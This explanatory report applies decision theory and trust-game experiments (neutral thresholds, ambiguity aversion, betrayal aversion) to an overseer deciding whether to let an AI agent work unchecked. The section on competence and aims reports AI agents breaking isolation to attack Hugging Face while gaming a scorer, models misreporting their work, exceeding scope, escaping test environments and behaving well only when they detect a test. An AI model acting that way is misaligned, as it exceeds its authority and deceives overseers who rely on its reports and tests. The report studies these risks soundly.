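# How people trust AI systems whose intentions are uncertain: ambiguity attitudes and betrayal aversion

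## The decision to rely on an AI whose aims are unknown

Economists say a person trusts when she chooses to risk a loss that depends on what somebody else does, although she could have stayed safe. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) applies this definition to AI, since someone who asks a language model for a literature review risks citing papers that do not exist. Questionnaires about attitudes to AI do not measure trust in this sense, because people may say they distrust a system and still rely on it.

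Decision theorists study how people act when they do not know the probabilities of the outcomes, and experimental economists have strangers decide whether to trust one another with money. Both have found people avoiding gambles that look worth taking, but they disagree about why. The disagreement matters for AI because companies now let AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with software tools) work without a person watching each step. Someone has to decide whether to let an AI system act on its own or to check, restrict or refuse it. This report calls that person the overseer.

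### One overseer, one agent

Suppose an overseer has one agent and one job for it, which is to move her firm's customer records to a new database. If she checks every step, the job gets done but takes up her time, and the result is worth 10 to her (in hundreds of euros, say). Or she can let the agent act alone. If it does what she intended, she keeps her time and the result is worth 15. If it pursues some other aim, such as making the migration look complete so that the automatic checks pass, she spends days repairing records and the result is worth 8.

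Let *p* be the probability that the agent does what she intended. Relying on it is then worth, on average,

15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 7*p*,

and this reaches the 10 that she gets from checking when *p* is at least (10 − 8)/(15 − 8) = 2/7, or about 0.29. This is the neutral threshold. It is low because she stands to gain 5 and to lose only 2. An agent that went its own way in two jobs out of three would still, on these numbers, be worth relying on.

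The threshold rises as the bad result gets worse. If an AI with the other aim would destroy the records, making the bad result worth 0 instead of 8, the overseer needs *p* to be at least 10/15, about 0.67. If the bad result is worth −100, she needs at least 110/115, about 0.96. So an overseer who refuses to hand over a job where failure would be a disaster may just be comparing expected values, and a good deal of caution about AI probably needs no further explanation.

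Reluctance means demanding a probability above the neutral threshold. Suppose that agents of this kind did what people intended in 60% of comparable jobs, but the overseer, facing payoffs of 10, 15 and 8, still checks every step. She may hold a pessimistic belief, putting *p* at 0.20 because she does not think the record carries over to her job. She may dislike risk. She may accept 60% as her best guess but hesitate because nobody can confirm it, which is an attitude to unknown probabilities. Or she may expect a breach of trust to hurt in itself, apart from the lost money. If that hurt were equivalent to losing 3, the bad outcome would be worth 5 to her instead of 8, and her threshold would rise to one half.

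The definition does not fit a pessimist neatly. She requires no more than 2/7 by her own estimate, but she thinks the agent falls short of it. Measured against the record, she requires more than a neutral person would, and an observer who sees only her refusals cannot tell her from an overseer who believes the record and wants better odds. Economists have argued mainly over attitudes to unknown probabilities and the dread of betrayal, but plain pessimism about AI is a rival explanation to both.

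### Risk and ambiguity

The neutral threshold counts every unit of money alike. Expected utility theory drops that assumption. Each outcome *x* has a utility *u*(*x*) for the person, she weights each utility by the probability of its outcome, and she picks the option with the highest total. The overseer then relies on the agent if

*p* · *u*(15) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(8) ≥ *u*(10),

which puts her threshold at [*u*(10) − *u*(8)] / [*u*(15) − *u*(8)]. With a straight-line utility this is 2/7 again. If each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before, she dislikes risk and the threshold rises, though not by much for mild curves: to 0.32 if utility is the square root of money, and to 0.35 if it is the logarithm. A threshold of one half takes something like −1/*x*², which is a lot of caution. Someone with that utility would give up an even chance of 15 or 8, worth 11.5 on average,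 for a sure 10. Moderate dislike of risk can therefore account for a little reluctance in the overseer's case, but hardly for a flat refusal at 60%. It also ought to show up in a bet on dice as much as in a bet on an agent, so an experimenter can measure it separately and allow for it.

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows *p*. People face risk when they know the probabilities, as with dice, and ambiguity when they do not. The overseer faces ambiguity, because nobody can tell her the probability that this agent will do what she intends with these records. Most dealings between people also involve ambiguity. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) remark in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* that probabilities of other people's decisions are rarely available, but that game theorists long assumed players could assign a probability to every uncertainty.

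The classical approach to ambiguity is subjective expected utility, the theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954. In this theory, a person forms her own probability for each event and uses it exactly as she would use a known one, so ambiguity itself does not affect her choices. An overseer whose best guess for *p* is 0.6 should act as if she knew that *p* is 0.6.

Many people make choices that violate Savage's theory, and the standard demonstration is Daniel Ellsberg's two-urn example from 1961. One urn holds equal numbers of green and red balls, and the other holds green and red balls in unknown proportions. A person chooses an urn, draws a ball, and wins a prize if it is the winning colour. People tend to prefer the known urn whether the winning colour is green or red. Under Savage's theory, no single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring the known urn when green wins implies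 that green has a chance below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring it when red wins implies the same for red, but the two chances must add up to one.

Ambiguity aversion means that a person prefers bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones, even when they consider both equally likely to pay off. Someone can therefore avoid the unknown urn without thinking that the experimenter has rigged it, and an overseer can hesitate to rely on an AI agent without thinking badly of it. How strongly people react to ambiguity, and whether they avoid or seek it, depends on the source of the uncertainty, meaning the mechanism that determines the outcome, such as a card draw, another person's choice or an AI system's behaviour.

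### The trust game

Most of the experimental evidence on betrayal comes from the trust game, which two strangers play, usually once and anonymously. Much of the later argument depends on the version that Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser used in 2004. The first player, the trustor, can choose a safe payoff of 10 for each player or leave the decision to the second player, the trustee. The trustee can then honour her trust, so that both get 15, or abuse it, taking 22 and leaving her with 8.

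| What happens | Overseer | Trustor | Trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first player keeps control | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| She relies on the other, who does as she hoped | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| She relies on the other, who does not | 8 | 8 | 22 |

The overseer has the same payoffs as the trustor, so the neutral threshold is 2/7 in both cases. Experimenters can ask a trustor directly for the lowest probability of a good outcome at which she would give up the safe payoff. They can then compare this minimum acceptable probability (MAP) with 2/7.

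Experimenters also use an older version, which Joyce Berg and colleagues introduced in 1995 and Yan and colleagues adapt for language models. The trustor sends any part of $10, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. The trustor breaks even if a third of the tripled money comes back. In a meta-analysis of games between humans, which Yan and colleagues use as their baseline, trustees returned an average of 37.2% of what they received, so trustors got back about $1.12 for each dollar they sent.

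The analogy with AI is weaker in the table's last column. A trustor knows what tempts the trustee, because the rules of the game state that he gets 22 if he betrays her and 15 if he doesn't. She is unsure only whether he will betray her. The overseer has no such figures for her agent. She does not know what other aim it might have, and she may doubt whether it is capable of betraying her at all. Because the payoffs match, the same arithmetic applies to both decisions, but people may not feel the same way about them.

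### Competence and aims

An agent can fail the overseer because it is unable to move the records properly, or because it is able to but does something else. Research on trust in AI has mostly studied ability. According to Yan and colleagues, the usual view is that AI systems have no intentions, so users judge whether a system is capable and reliable, not whether it is honest or well-meaning. They consider this assumption increasingly outdated for modern language models. An agent's behaviour may steer towards a result other than the one the overseer asked for, and this matters to her whether or not the agent has intentions in the full human sense.

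Events in 2026 gave overseers grounds for that worry. In July, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assignment. The investigators had to rely for much of the reading on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so some details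 may change, but the agents plainly did not lack skill. In September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, describes a model that was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks unaided, but less honest about what it had done and prone to push ahead without asking permission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which large developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or passed off false results as real. The overseer cannot work out her *p* from that count, because it does not include the number of jobs in which nothing went wrong.

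She could instead try to estimate *p* from tests. Tests work tolerably well for competence, because an agent that cannot move a database cannot move one in a test either. Aims are harder to test, because an agent with other aims may still behave as it should whenever it detects a test, in which case she learns little from a pass.

Bayes' rule shows how little. Suppose that an agent with the intended aim always passes, and that an agent with another aim passes with probability *q*. An overseer who starts from *p* should move, after a pass, to

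*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*].

Suppose she starts with a 0.20 probability that the agent is not wayward, below the threshold of 0.29. If the test catches nine wayward agents in ten, *q* is 0.1, a pass raises her probability to 0.71, and she should let the agent work alone. If it catches only one in ten, *q* is 0.9, a pass raises her probability to just 0.22, and she should keep checking. Running more tests of the same kind may not help much, because an agent that recognises one will probably recognise the next. She also has no firm value for *q*, so part of the ambiguity about the agent becomes ambiguity about the test.

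After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Within weeks OpenAI had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within scope. The findings are compatible because they concern different models, but an overseer who had assumed the 0% applied to the whole line of models would have been wrong.

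OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for its next release, in November. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's main findings from it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most tests of alignment, or whether a model does what people want, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real work. In the terms used above, evaluation awareness could raise *q*. An unchanged score is weaker evidence than before if the model recognises the test more often, and thezvi draws much the same conclusion.

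### Who took part in the experiments

Most experiments on how people decide in such a position used students or paid online participants, not professional overseers. Li and colleagues ran theirs with 248 students of Erasmus University Rotterdam, who earned €14.68 on average in a 45-minute session. A professional might be more or less willing than these students to rely on the agent. She may have read its logs for months, which could make the unknown probability less troubling to her. But she also answers to an employer. If she could lose her job over a botched migration, her bad outcome is worse than 8, and her neutral threshold is higher than 2/7 even before accounting for her attitude to ambiguity or betrayal.

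## Betrayal aversion: the case from trust games

A trustor may turn down a gamble at good odds because she dislikes risk or because she minds a stranger getting 22 while she gets 8. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, measured both motives and found that they left much of people's reluctance to trust unexplained. They attributed the rest to betrayal aversion. On this view, a loss hurts more when someone she trusted causes it, so she is less willing to risk it than to risk the same loss by chance.

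### One gamble, three tasks

Each participant faced one of three tasks. All three used the trust game's payoffs for the first player, and each point was worth a dollar.

In the trust game, the trustee decides how the gamble ends. In what Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the risky dictator game, a second person still receives 10, 15 or 22 but makes no decision. If the first player takes the gamble, the experimenters draw a marble from a bowl to determine the outcome. The decision problem uses the same draw but has no second person, so it is an ordinary lottery.

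A risk-neutral player would take the lottery at a probability of 2/7, so demanding a higher probability there reflects dislike of risk. The risky dictator game adds a passive second person, and the player's feelings about his payoff could raise or lower the probability she demands. The gamble always pays him more than the safe option does, and it raises the total from 20 to 30, so a generous player should accept a lower probability, while one who hates to end up behind should want a higher one. The trust game keeps both players' payoffs the same and differs only in that the second person, who can gain from her loss, now decides the outcome. Any extra probability she demands must have to do with that.

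### How the experimenters found each person's cutoff

A trustor's refusal, like an overseer's, may simply reflect a low opinion of the other party, so counting how many people took the gamble in each task would not have been enough to show betrayal aversion. Bohnet and Zeckhauser therefore asked each person for their minimum acceptable probability (MAP) and made the payments depend on the answer.

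In the trust game, each trustee committed to sharing or taking the 22 before he knew whether his trustor would trust him. At the same time, each trustor wrote down her minimum acceptable probability (MAP), the lowest probability that her partner had chosen to share at which she would give up the 10. The experimenters then calculated *p*\*, the proportion of trustees in the session who had chosen to share. If *p*\* was at least as high as a trustor's MAP, she trusted, and her own partner's choice determined her payoff. If *p*\* was lower, both players got 10.

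If 29% of trustees in a session share, a trustor who wrote 0.25 trusts her partner and has a 29% chance of being paired with one who shares. A trustor who wrote 0.50 keeps her 10 points. Trustors knew this rule when they answered but did not know *p*\*. Trustees did not know that trustors were naming cutoffs, so they had no reason to share just to raise *p*\*.

Nine of the 31 trustees chose to share, so *p*\* was 0.29. The experimenters later used the same value in the other two tasks. They wrote it on paper, sealed it in an envelope and taped the envelope to the blackboard. Participants knew that the probability had already been set, but not how. Those with a MAP of 0.29 or less then faced a draw from a bowl of 29 white and 71 black marbles. All participants had to pass a quiz on how MAPs and *p*\* determined payments before making any decisions.

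### What people demanded

On average, the 31 trustors required a 54% chance of a good outcome. The 29 first players in the risky dictator game, which had the same payoffs for both people as the trust game, required 32%, and the 25 people in the plain lottery required 37%. The 22-point gap between the trust game and the risky dictator game is statistically significant, but the difference between the risky dictator game and the lottery is not.

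In both chance tasks, the most common answer was 0.29, almost exactly the break-even probability. In the trust game, it was 0.75. So a fair number of these students could work out the break-even probability, yet most trustors, who came from the same pool and passed a similar quiz, required a much higher one. Still, only 85 people stated a MAP, and different people did each task.

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, ran the experiment in five more countries with 688 new participants, all university students. They had the instructions translated and then translated back, and scaled the payments to local pay for student research assistants. The American figures below come from the 2004 study. The first three columns of numbers give mean MAPs, with the number of first players in brackets.

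| Country | Trust game | Risky dictator game | Lottery alone | Gap between the first two | Trustees who shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.51 (49) | 0.43 (32) | 0.47 (30) | 0.08 | 35% |
| China | 0.58 (21) | 0.49 (21) | 0.40 (24) | 0.09 | 29% |
| Oman | 0.72 (29) | 0.47 (22) | 0.59 (24) | 0.25 | 32% |
| Switzerland | 0.51 (25) | 0.40 (24) | 0.48 (22) | 0.11 | 28% |
| Turkey | 0.49 (35) | 0.33 (21) | 0.40 (30) | 0.16 | 46% |
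| United States | 0.54 (31) | 0.32 (29) | 0.37 (25) | 0.22 | 29% |
| All | 0.55 (190) | 0.40 (149) | 0.45 (155) | 0.15 | |

Trustors demanded better odds than players in the risky dictator game in all six countries. The gap was significant in Oman, the United States and Turkey, weakly significant in Switzerland, and not significant in Brazil or China. The Chinese groups had only 21 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate aversion to betrayal there. The second player's payoff had no significant effect in any country. Women asked for better odds than men in every task, but the gap between the trust game and the risky dictator game was nearly the same for both sexes, at 0.14 and 0.15.

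American trustors lost almost nothing by being reluctant to trust, because 29% of trustees shared, which made trusting worth 10.03 points on average against a sure 10. In Turkey, 46% of trustees shared and trusting was worth 11.2 points on average, yet the average trustor wanted at least a 49% chance of sharing before trusting.

Surveys regularly put trust in Brazil among the lowest in the world, but Brazil has the smallest gap of the six countries. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Brazilians may trust little because they expect others to be untrustworthy. That expectation would affect survey answers but should not affect a MAP, which records only the odds a person requires.

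### The price of a betrayal

The explanation translates easily into the arithmetic of the neutral threshold. Suppose that a betrayal costs the trustor *c* on top of the money she loses. The bad outcome is then worth 8 − *c* to her, and she is indifferent between trusting and playing safe when

15*p* + (8 − *c*)(1 − *p*) = 10, which gives *p* = (2 + *c*)/(7 + *c*).

When *c* = 0, the threshold is again 2/7. When *c* = 2, meaning the betrayal hurts as much as losing the two points she gave up by not playing safe, the threshold is 4/9, or 0.44. An overseer who felt this way about her AI agent would keep checking an agent that did what she intended in 40% of jobs, although relying on it would give better results on average.

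Bohnet and colleagues use a more general version, which does not assume that she is neutral about risk. They give the good outcome a utility of 1, the bad outcome 0 and the safe payoff *s*. In the risky dictator game her MAP is then simply *s*, which already includes her dislike of risk and her feelings about the other player's payoff. If betrayal lowers the utility of the bad outcome from 0 to −*b*, her MAP in the trust game becomes

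(*s* + *b*)/(1 + *b*).

This is the same formula as before if *s* is 2/7 and *b* is *c*/7. Solving for *b* gives *b* = (MAP − *s*)/(1 − MAP), so we can roughly estimate the cost of betrayal from the average answers. For the Americans, *b* is 0.22/0.46, or about 0.48. Since one unit of utility covers the seven points between 8 and 15, that comes to a little over three dollars for someone who values every dollar equally, which is more than the two dollars a betrayed trustor actually lost. For all six countries together, the cost is about 2.3 points. These figures treat the average of many people's cutoffs as if it were one person's, so they show only the approximate size of the effect.

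These estimates are also net of any pleasure the trustor takes in having her trust honoured, beyond the pleasure of winning 15 in a lottery. If that pleasure is worth *h*, her threshold drops to (2 + *c*)/(7 + *c* + *h*), and the true disutility of betrayal, *c*, must be higher than the estimate to produce the same MAP.

The formula's implications for high-stakes jobs depend on whether *c*, the added disutility of being betrayed, grows with the loss. If an overseer's bad result is worth −100, her neutral threshold is about 0.96, and a *c* of 2 would raise it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If *c* stays at 2 however large the loss, betrayal aversion matters for everyday delegation and hardly at all for disasters. Bohnet and colleagues apparently think *c* grows. They suggest that political leaders would rather face a 1% chance of dying in an accident than a 0.8% chance of being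 killed by a subordinate. By the same arithmetic, this preference requires the betrayal to be at least a quarter as bad as the death. But they never varied the payoffs, so the claim is an extrapolation from students who had two points to lose.

### Why ambiguity should not affect a MAP

A trustor can hardly know how many of the strangers in the room will share, so the trust game looks like a clear case of ambiguity. In a footnote, Bohnet and colleagues grant that *p*\* may have seemed more uncertain in the trust game than in the other tasks, but argue that this cannot matter because a MAP is a cutoff, not an estimate of *p*\*.

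Bohnet and Zeckhauser compared a MAP to the most a shopper says she would pay for something, given that she will buy it at the market price if that is lower. She does not need to know the market price to answer, and she has no reason to misstate her limit. The trustor is in the same position. Suppose she would accept the gamble at any probability of 0.45 or higher. If she writes 0.55 and *p*\* turns out to be 0.50, she misses a gamble she wanted. If she writes 0.35 and *p*\* is 0.40, she has to take one she did not want. Writing 0.45 avoids both mistakes, whatever she thinks about the other people in the room.

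She also never has to accept a gamble at unknown odds. If her answer commits her to trusting when *p*\* is 0.60, for example, she has a 60% chance of a partner who shares, just as she would with 60 white marbles in a bowl. A trustor who hates ambiguity and one who is indifferent to it should therefore write the same number, provided they feel the same about risk and betrayal. A pessimist who expects only one stranger in ten to share will expect to end up with the safe 10, but this gives her no reason to change the odds at which she would trust. If this argument is right, the MAP design rules out both ambiguity aversion and pessimism as alternative explanations to betrayal aversion.

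It does assume that the trustor thinks *p*\* might fall close to her cutoff. If she is certain that fewer than 40% of strangers will share, she loses nothing by writing 0.75 when her real cutoff is 0.45, because she gets the safe payoff either way. Bohnet and Zeckhauser state this condition themselves, and it means that pessimism could make some people careless about their answers. It also assumes that the trustor considers each possible value of *p*\* separately, as expected utility theory requires. Economists who favour the ambiguity explanation deny that people do this. The quiz ensured that participants understood the result of each combination of MAP and *p*\*, but it could not ensure that they chose their cutoff by considering the possible values one at a time.

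### Betrayal or loss of control

Even if ambiguity and beliefs don't affect MAPs, the gap between the two games shows only that people want better odds when a person decides, and they might have reasons other than betrayal. Bohnet and Zeckhauser discuss several, and the most serious is that people may dislike handing control to somebody else. A trustor who felt this way would lose the equivalent of *K* points as soon as she trusted, however things turned out, and her threshold would be (2 + *K*)/7. A *K* of about 1.5 points would produce the whole American gap. Other trustors might find it a burden to judge a stranger's character, or might dislike owing 15 points to someone's kindness.

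Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that MAPs alone cannot separate these motives from betrayal aversion, since a MAP does not show which outcome the person values less. They appeal instead to experiments in which employers offer a generous wage and hope for hard work in return. In several of these, employers paid to punish workers who took the wage and shirked. Someone who only disliked giving up control would have no reason to punish workers afterwards. The argument is fair, but it shows that people resent betrayal once it has happened. Betrayal aversion explains the MAP gap only if people also anticipate that resentment and act on it.

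Butler and Miller (2015), in *Social Risk and the Dimensionality of Intentions*, tested the control explanation more directly. They kept the payoffs from the 2004 study, reproduced its original comparison, and added a version in which the trustee knows the possible outcomes and makes a choice, but the experimenters have relabelled the options so that he cannot foresee which outcome he is choosing. The trustor still gives up control to a person whose interests conflict with hers, but he cannot betray her on purpose. MAPs in this version were lower than in the ordinary trust game, and even lower than in the version settled by a chance device. They should have stayed high if giving up control were the problem.

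The first of these results supports betrayal aversion. The second is hard to explain, because if people mind only betrayal, they should be indifferent between a trustee who cannot betray and a bowl of marbles. Butler and Miller look to social psychology for an explanation. They also report that Humphrey and Mondorf, using a partly similar design in 2014, reached the opposite conclusion and found people just as unwilling to cede control to an agent who could not form intentions. The role of intentions is therefore less settled than the MAP gap itself.

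Researchers disagree about whether betrayal requires an intention. According to *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, some hold that a person must have meant to betray for their own benefit, while others also apply the word to products that cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. Under the broader definition, an AI agent could betray its overseer whether or not it intended to. However, in the financial-market experiment in *Till Tech Do Us Part*, investors showed no betrayal aversion towards an algorithmic adviser.

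### Keeping the odds and hiding the betrayal

The other main line of evidence does not use cutoffs. Aimone and Houser (2012, *What you don't know won't hurt you*) argue that people in earlier experiments may have treated the tasks differently for reasons unrelated to betrayal, such as loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. They therefore kept the gamble the same and varied only whether the trustor would find out that her partner had betrayed her.

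*Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) describes the treatments, which first appeared in their 2009 working paper. The trustor can split $10 equally with her partner or trust him. If she trusts him, the money triples, and he either splits the $30 equally or keeps $28 and leaves her $2. She breaks even on average if the probability that he shares is 3/13, or about 0.23.

In the basic version, the partner's decision determined the trustor's payment, and 65.4% of trustors trusted. In another version, a computer held a set of decisions identical to those the trustees in the session had made. A trustor who gambled was paid according to a random draw from this set, while her partner received what he had chosen for himself. If she got $2, she knew that somebody in the room had betrayed a trustor, but not whether her own partner had. In this version, 92.0% gambled. When trustors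 could choose between their partner's decision, the computer's draw and the safe $5, none took the $5.

Across these versions about two-thirds of trustees betrayed, so the gamble paid $6.38 on average, compared with a safe $5. The trustors who refused in the basic version therefore gave up money on average, and most of them would presumably have gambled if they could have avoided learning what their partner did. Aimone and Houser estimate that betrayal aversion reduces investment by about one-third when the probability of betrayal is held fixed, which matches the drop from 100% to 65.4%.

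This comparison is less vulnerable than the MAP design to several of the objections. The computer's decisions copy the trustees', so a trustor has the same chance of getting $15 in both versions and knows equally little about that chance. Unknown odds should therefore put her off equally in both. Pessimism about strangers should also lower trust in both versions. The possible losses are identical, so loss aversion can't explain a difference between them. She chooses between two options, so the result doesn't depend on whether she reasons correctly about a cutoff. She also gives up control in both versions to strangers' decisions that she cannot influence.

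Envy gives the trustor no reason to prefer either version if she minds being behind her partner in proportion to the gap. With the computer, her payment no longer moves together with his, so she could get $15 while he takes $28, or $2 while he gets $15. But suppose that trustees share with probability *p* and that the computer's draw is independent of what her partner chose. In the basic version, she ends up $26 behind with probability 1 − *p*, so she is $26(1 − *p*) behind on average. With the computer, she is $13 behind with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and $26 behind with probability (1 − *p*)², which also averages $26(1 − *p*).

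Ambiguity could explain the result only if people were more comfortable with a computer's draw from strangers' decisions than with one stranger's decision, although the unknown odds are the same. That may well be true, but it is a more specific claim than that people dislike unknown probabilities. The experiment also does not show exactly what the trustors were avoiding. Aimone and Houser acknowledge that earlier studies had not separated the dislike of being betrayed from the dislike of knowing about it. The groups were also small, since half of the 228 participants were trustors and they were spread over four treatments, so each percentage is based on fewer than thirty people on average.

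In the treatment added in 2011, trustees also knew that the computer would shield trustors from the news, and the betrayal rate rose from 66.3% to 85.3%. Aimone and Houser infer that trustees ordinarily hold back partly because they expect their partners to be hurt, and that a group with betrayal-averse members can therefore trade more profitably than a group without them. Some trustees may instead have found it easier to take the $28 once the loss would fall on a random person rather than their own partner. The higher betrayal rate reduced the gamble's expected value to $3.91, and only 58.8% of trustors took it. This suggests that trustors shielded from the news still considered whether they could expect to gain or lose money.

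### The brain-imaging study

Aimone, Houser and Bernd Weber adapted this design for a brain scanner in *Neural Signature of Betrayal Aversion* (2014). Thirty trustors made 82 decisions each. In half, they faced human trustees, whose choices the experimenters had collected in advance. In the other half, a computer made the trustee's choice at random. Another person still received the trustee's payoff in the computer rounds, so the trustor's feelings about someone else's income applied to both halves.

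*Trust Games and Beyond*, a review that also covers contrary evidence, reports that trustors trusted human partners 49% of the time and the computer 63% of the time. The difference came from male trustors. Brain scans linked decisions that risked betrayal by a partner to activity in the anterior insula, a region that neuroscientists associate with unpleasant feelings. This fits the idea that people anticipate the hurt of betrayal, but the insula is active in many other situations, so the behaviour is the stronger evidence.

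Each trustor in this study faced both kinds of partner, so the comparison does not depend on having similar people in different groups. The drawback is that trustors may anchor on the first game they see. Bohnet and colleagues found this tendency in their pilot studies, so they gave each participant only one task. The difference between the sexes is also hard to reconcile with their results, since women in the six countries raised their MAPs for a human trustee almost exactly as much as men did. Only thirty people were scanned in this study, so the difference may be due to chance.

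## Ambiguity attitudes that depend on the source

In most of the betrayal experiments, people treated a stranger's choice differently from a draw out of a bowl. Economists who study ambiguity find a similar difference where betrayal is impossible, for instance between a bet on known odds and a bet on the weather in a distant country. They infer that people have a separate attitude to each source of uncertainty. On this view, a stranger's choice and an AI agent's behaviour are two such sources. An overseer could be reluctant to rely on the agent for the same reason that she would be reluctant to bet on foreign weather.

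### From two urns to many sources

Someone betting on green from Ellsberg's unknown urn will readily switch to red, and the same is true of the colours in the known urn. She objects only to trading a bet on the known urn for a bet on the unknown one. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010) build a general theory on this observation in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*. They argue that a person's bets within a single source of uncertainty, such as an urn, depend only on how likely she thinks the events are, but that she may treat equally likely events from different sources differently.

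Unknown odds can also attract people. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky reported in 1991 that people who felt knowledgeable about a subject preferred betting on their own judgement to betting on a chance device with the same odds, while people who felt ignorant did not. So an overseer who knows her agent well and gives it a 60% chance of success might rather bet on it than on dice with a 60% chance of winning, while a newcomer with the same estimate might choose the dice.

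To describe such people, Abdellaoui and colleagues use the utility of each outcome, the person's own probability *P*(*E*) for each event *E*, and a source function *f* for each source. The event's weight in her decision is

*W*(*E*) = *f*(*P*(*E*)).

In Savage's theory, *f*(*p*) = *p* for every source. Suppose instead that a person's curve for the known urn gives a probability of one half a weight of 0.50, and her curve for the unknown urn gives it a weight of 0.45. She will prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins, although she thinks green and red are equally likely in both. Her two weights for the unknown urn add to 0.90, but her probabilities still add to 1, so the contradiction in Ellsberg's example disappears.

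The colours in an urn are plainly interchangeable, but with real events the experimenter has to find out how likely each person thinks they are. Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 62 students to bet on the French stock index, the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a remote country, all on a day about three months ahead. For Paris, they looked for the temperature at which a student was equally happy to bet on a warmer or a colder day, which meant that the student gave each side a probability of one half. They split each side in the same way until they reached events with a probability of one eighth. Then they asked what sure sum the student would value as much as a bet paying €1,000 if a given event happened.

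They summarised each source function by its best-fitting straight line, *c* + *sp*. The index *a* = 1 − *s* measures insensitivity, because a flatter line means that the weight reacts less to the probability. The index *b* = 1 − *s* − 2*c* measures pessimism, or how far the line lies below the diagonal on average. For the half of the students who had a chance of being paid for one of their choices, the average curve gave a *b* of −0.11 for known probabilities, −0.01 for Paris, 0.05 for the stock index and 0.06 for the remote country. Ambiguity aversion is the *b* for an unknown source minus the *b* for known probabilities, so it was largest for the remote country, at 0.17.

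An individual's attitudes could differ much more between sources. One student had a *b* of 0.13 for known probabilities, 0.12 for Paris and 0.55 for the remote country. He was no more averse to betting on Paris weather than on a lottery, but he demanded much better terms to bet on weather in the remote country that he considered equally likely.

The group results are less decisive. In the paid group, the pessimism index depended significantly on the source, but much of that effect came from the contrast between known probabilities and the natural sources. When Abdellaoui and colleagues compared the three natural sources with one another, they found a significant difference only between Paris and the remote country, and only for events with a probability below one half. For the other half of the students, who answered hypothetical questions, the curves did not differ significantly between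 sources.

### The usual curve

The typical source function is steep near impossibility, flatter in the middle and steep again near certainty. Abdellaoui and colleagues found this shape even with urns. They gave 67 other students one urn with eight balls in eight different colours, and a second urn with eight balls where some of those colours might be missing and others repeated. The students named the sure amount they valued as much as a chance to win €25 by drawing one of several winning colours. The table gives the median weights.

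| Winning colours | Probability | Weight, known urn | Weight, unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

People treated the known and unknown urns significantly differently only when the probability of winning was above one half. Aversion to ambiguity alone doesn't explain this, because it would make the unknown urn less attractive at every probability. Abdellaoui and colleagues explain the pattern by adding insensitivity, which pulls all weights towards the middle. When the odds are unknown, aversion and insensitivity both lower the weight of a likely win. For an unlikely win, aversion lowers the weight and insensitivity raises it, and here the two effects roughly cancelled out.

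With natural events, insensitivity often outweighs ambiguity aversion at low probabilities, so people seek ambiguity. The largest body of evidence comes from *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025), in which 2,177 members of a Dutch household panel chose between lotteries and bets on the Amsterdam stock index. The paper calculates how often a participant with median attitudes would choose the stock bet over a lottery she considered equally likely to pay. She would choose the stock bet 95% of the time when that probability was 25%, 36% of the time when it was 50%, and 1% of the time when it was 75%.

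The curve explains why some people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. They give a lot of weight to a small chance of winning and too little to a large chance that nothing will go wrong. The curve also implies that new information changes decisions less than it should. An overseer might read a good test result, correctly revise her estimate of the agent by Bayes' rule, and still act much as before, because her estimate has moved along the flat part of the curve.

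### Measuring the attitude without knowing the belief

Experimenters can avoid estimating utilities and curves if they ask for matching probabilities. The matching probability of an event is the known probability *m* of winning a prize that a person finds exactly as good as winning the same prize if the event happens. Write *w* for her curve for known probabilities and *f* for her curve for the source. Then

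*w*(*m*) = *f*(*P*(*E*)).

Both bets have the same prize, so its utility cancels out. If she treats known probabilities at face value, *m* is the event's weight. If she distorts them, *m* still measures how she treats the source compared with known odds. Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker proved in *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* (2016) that matching probabilities capture ambiguity attitudes. They also found that more insensitive people were less likely to hold shares or own a private business.

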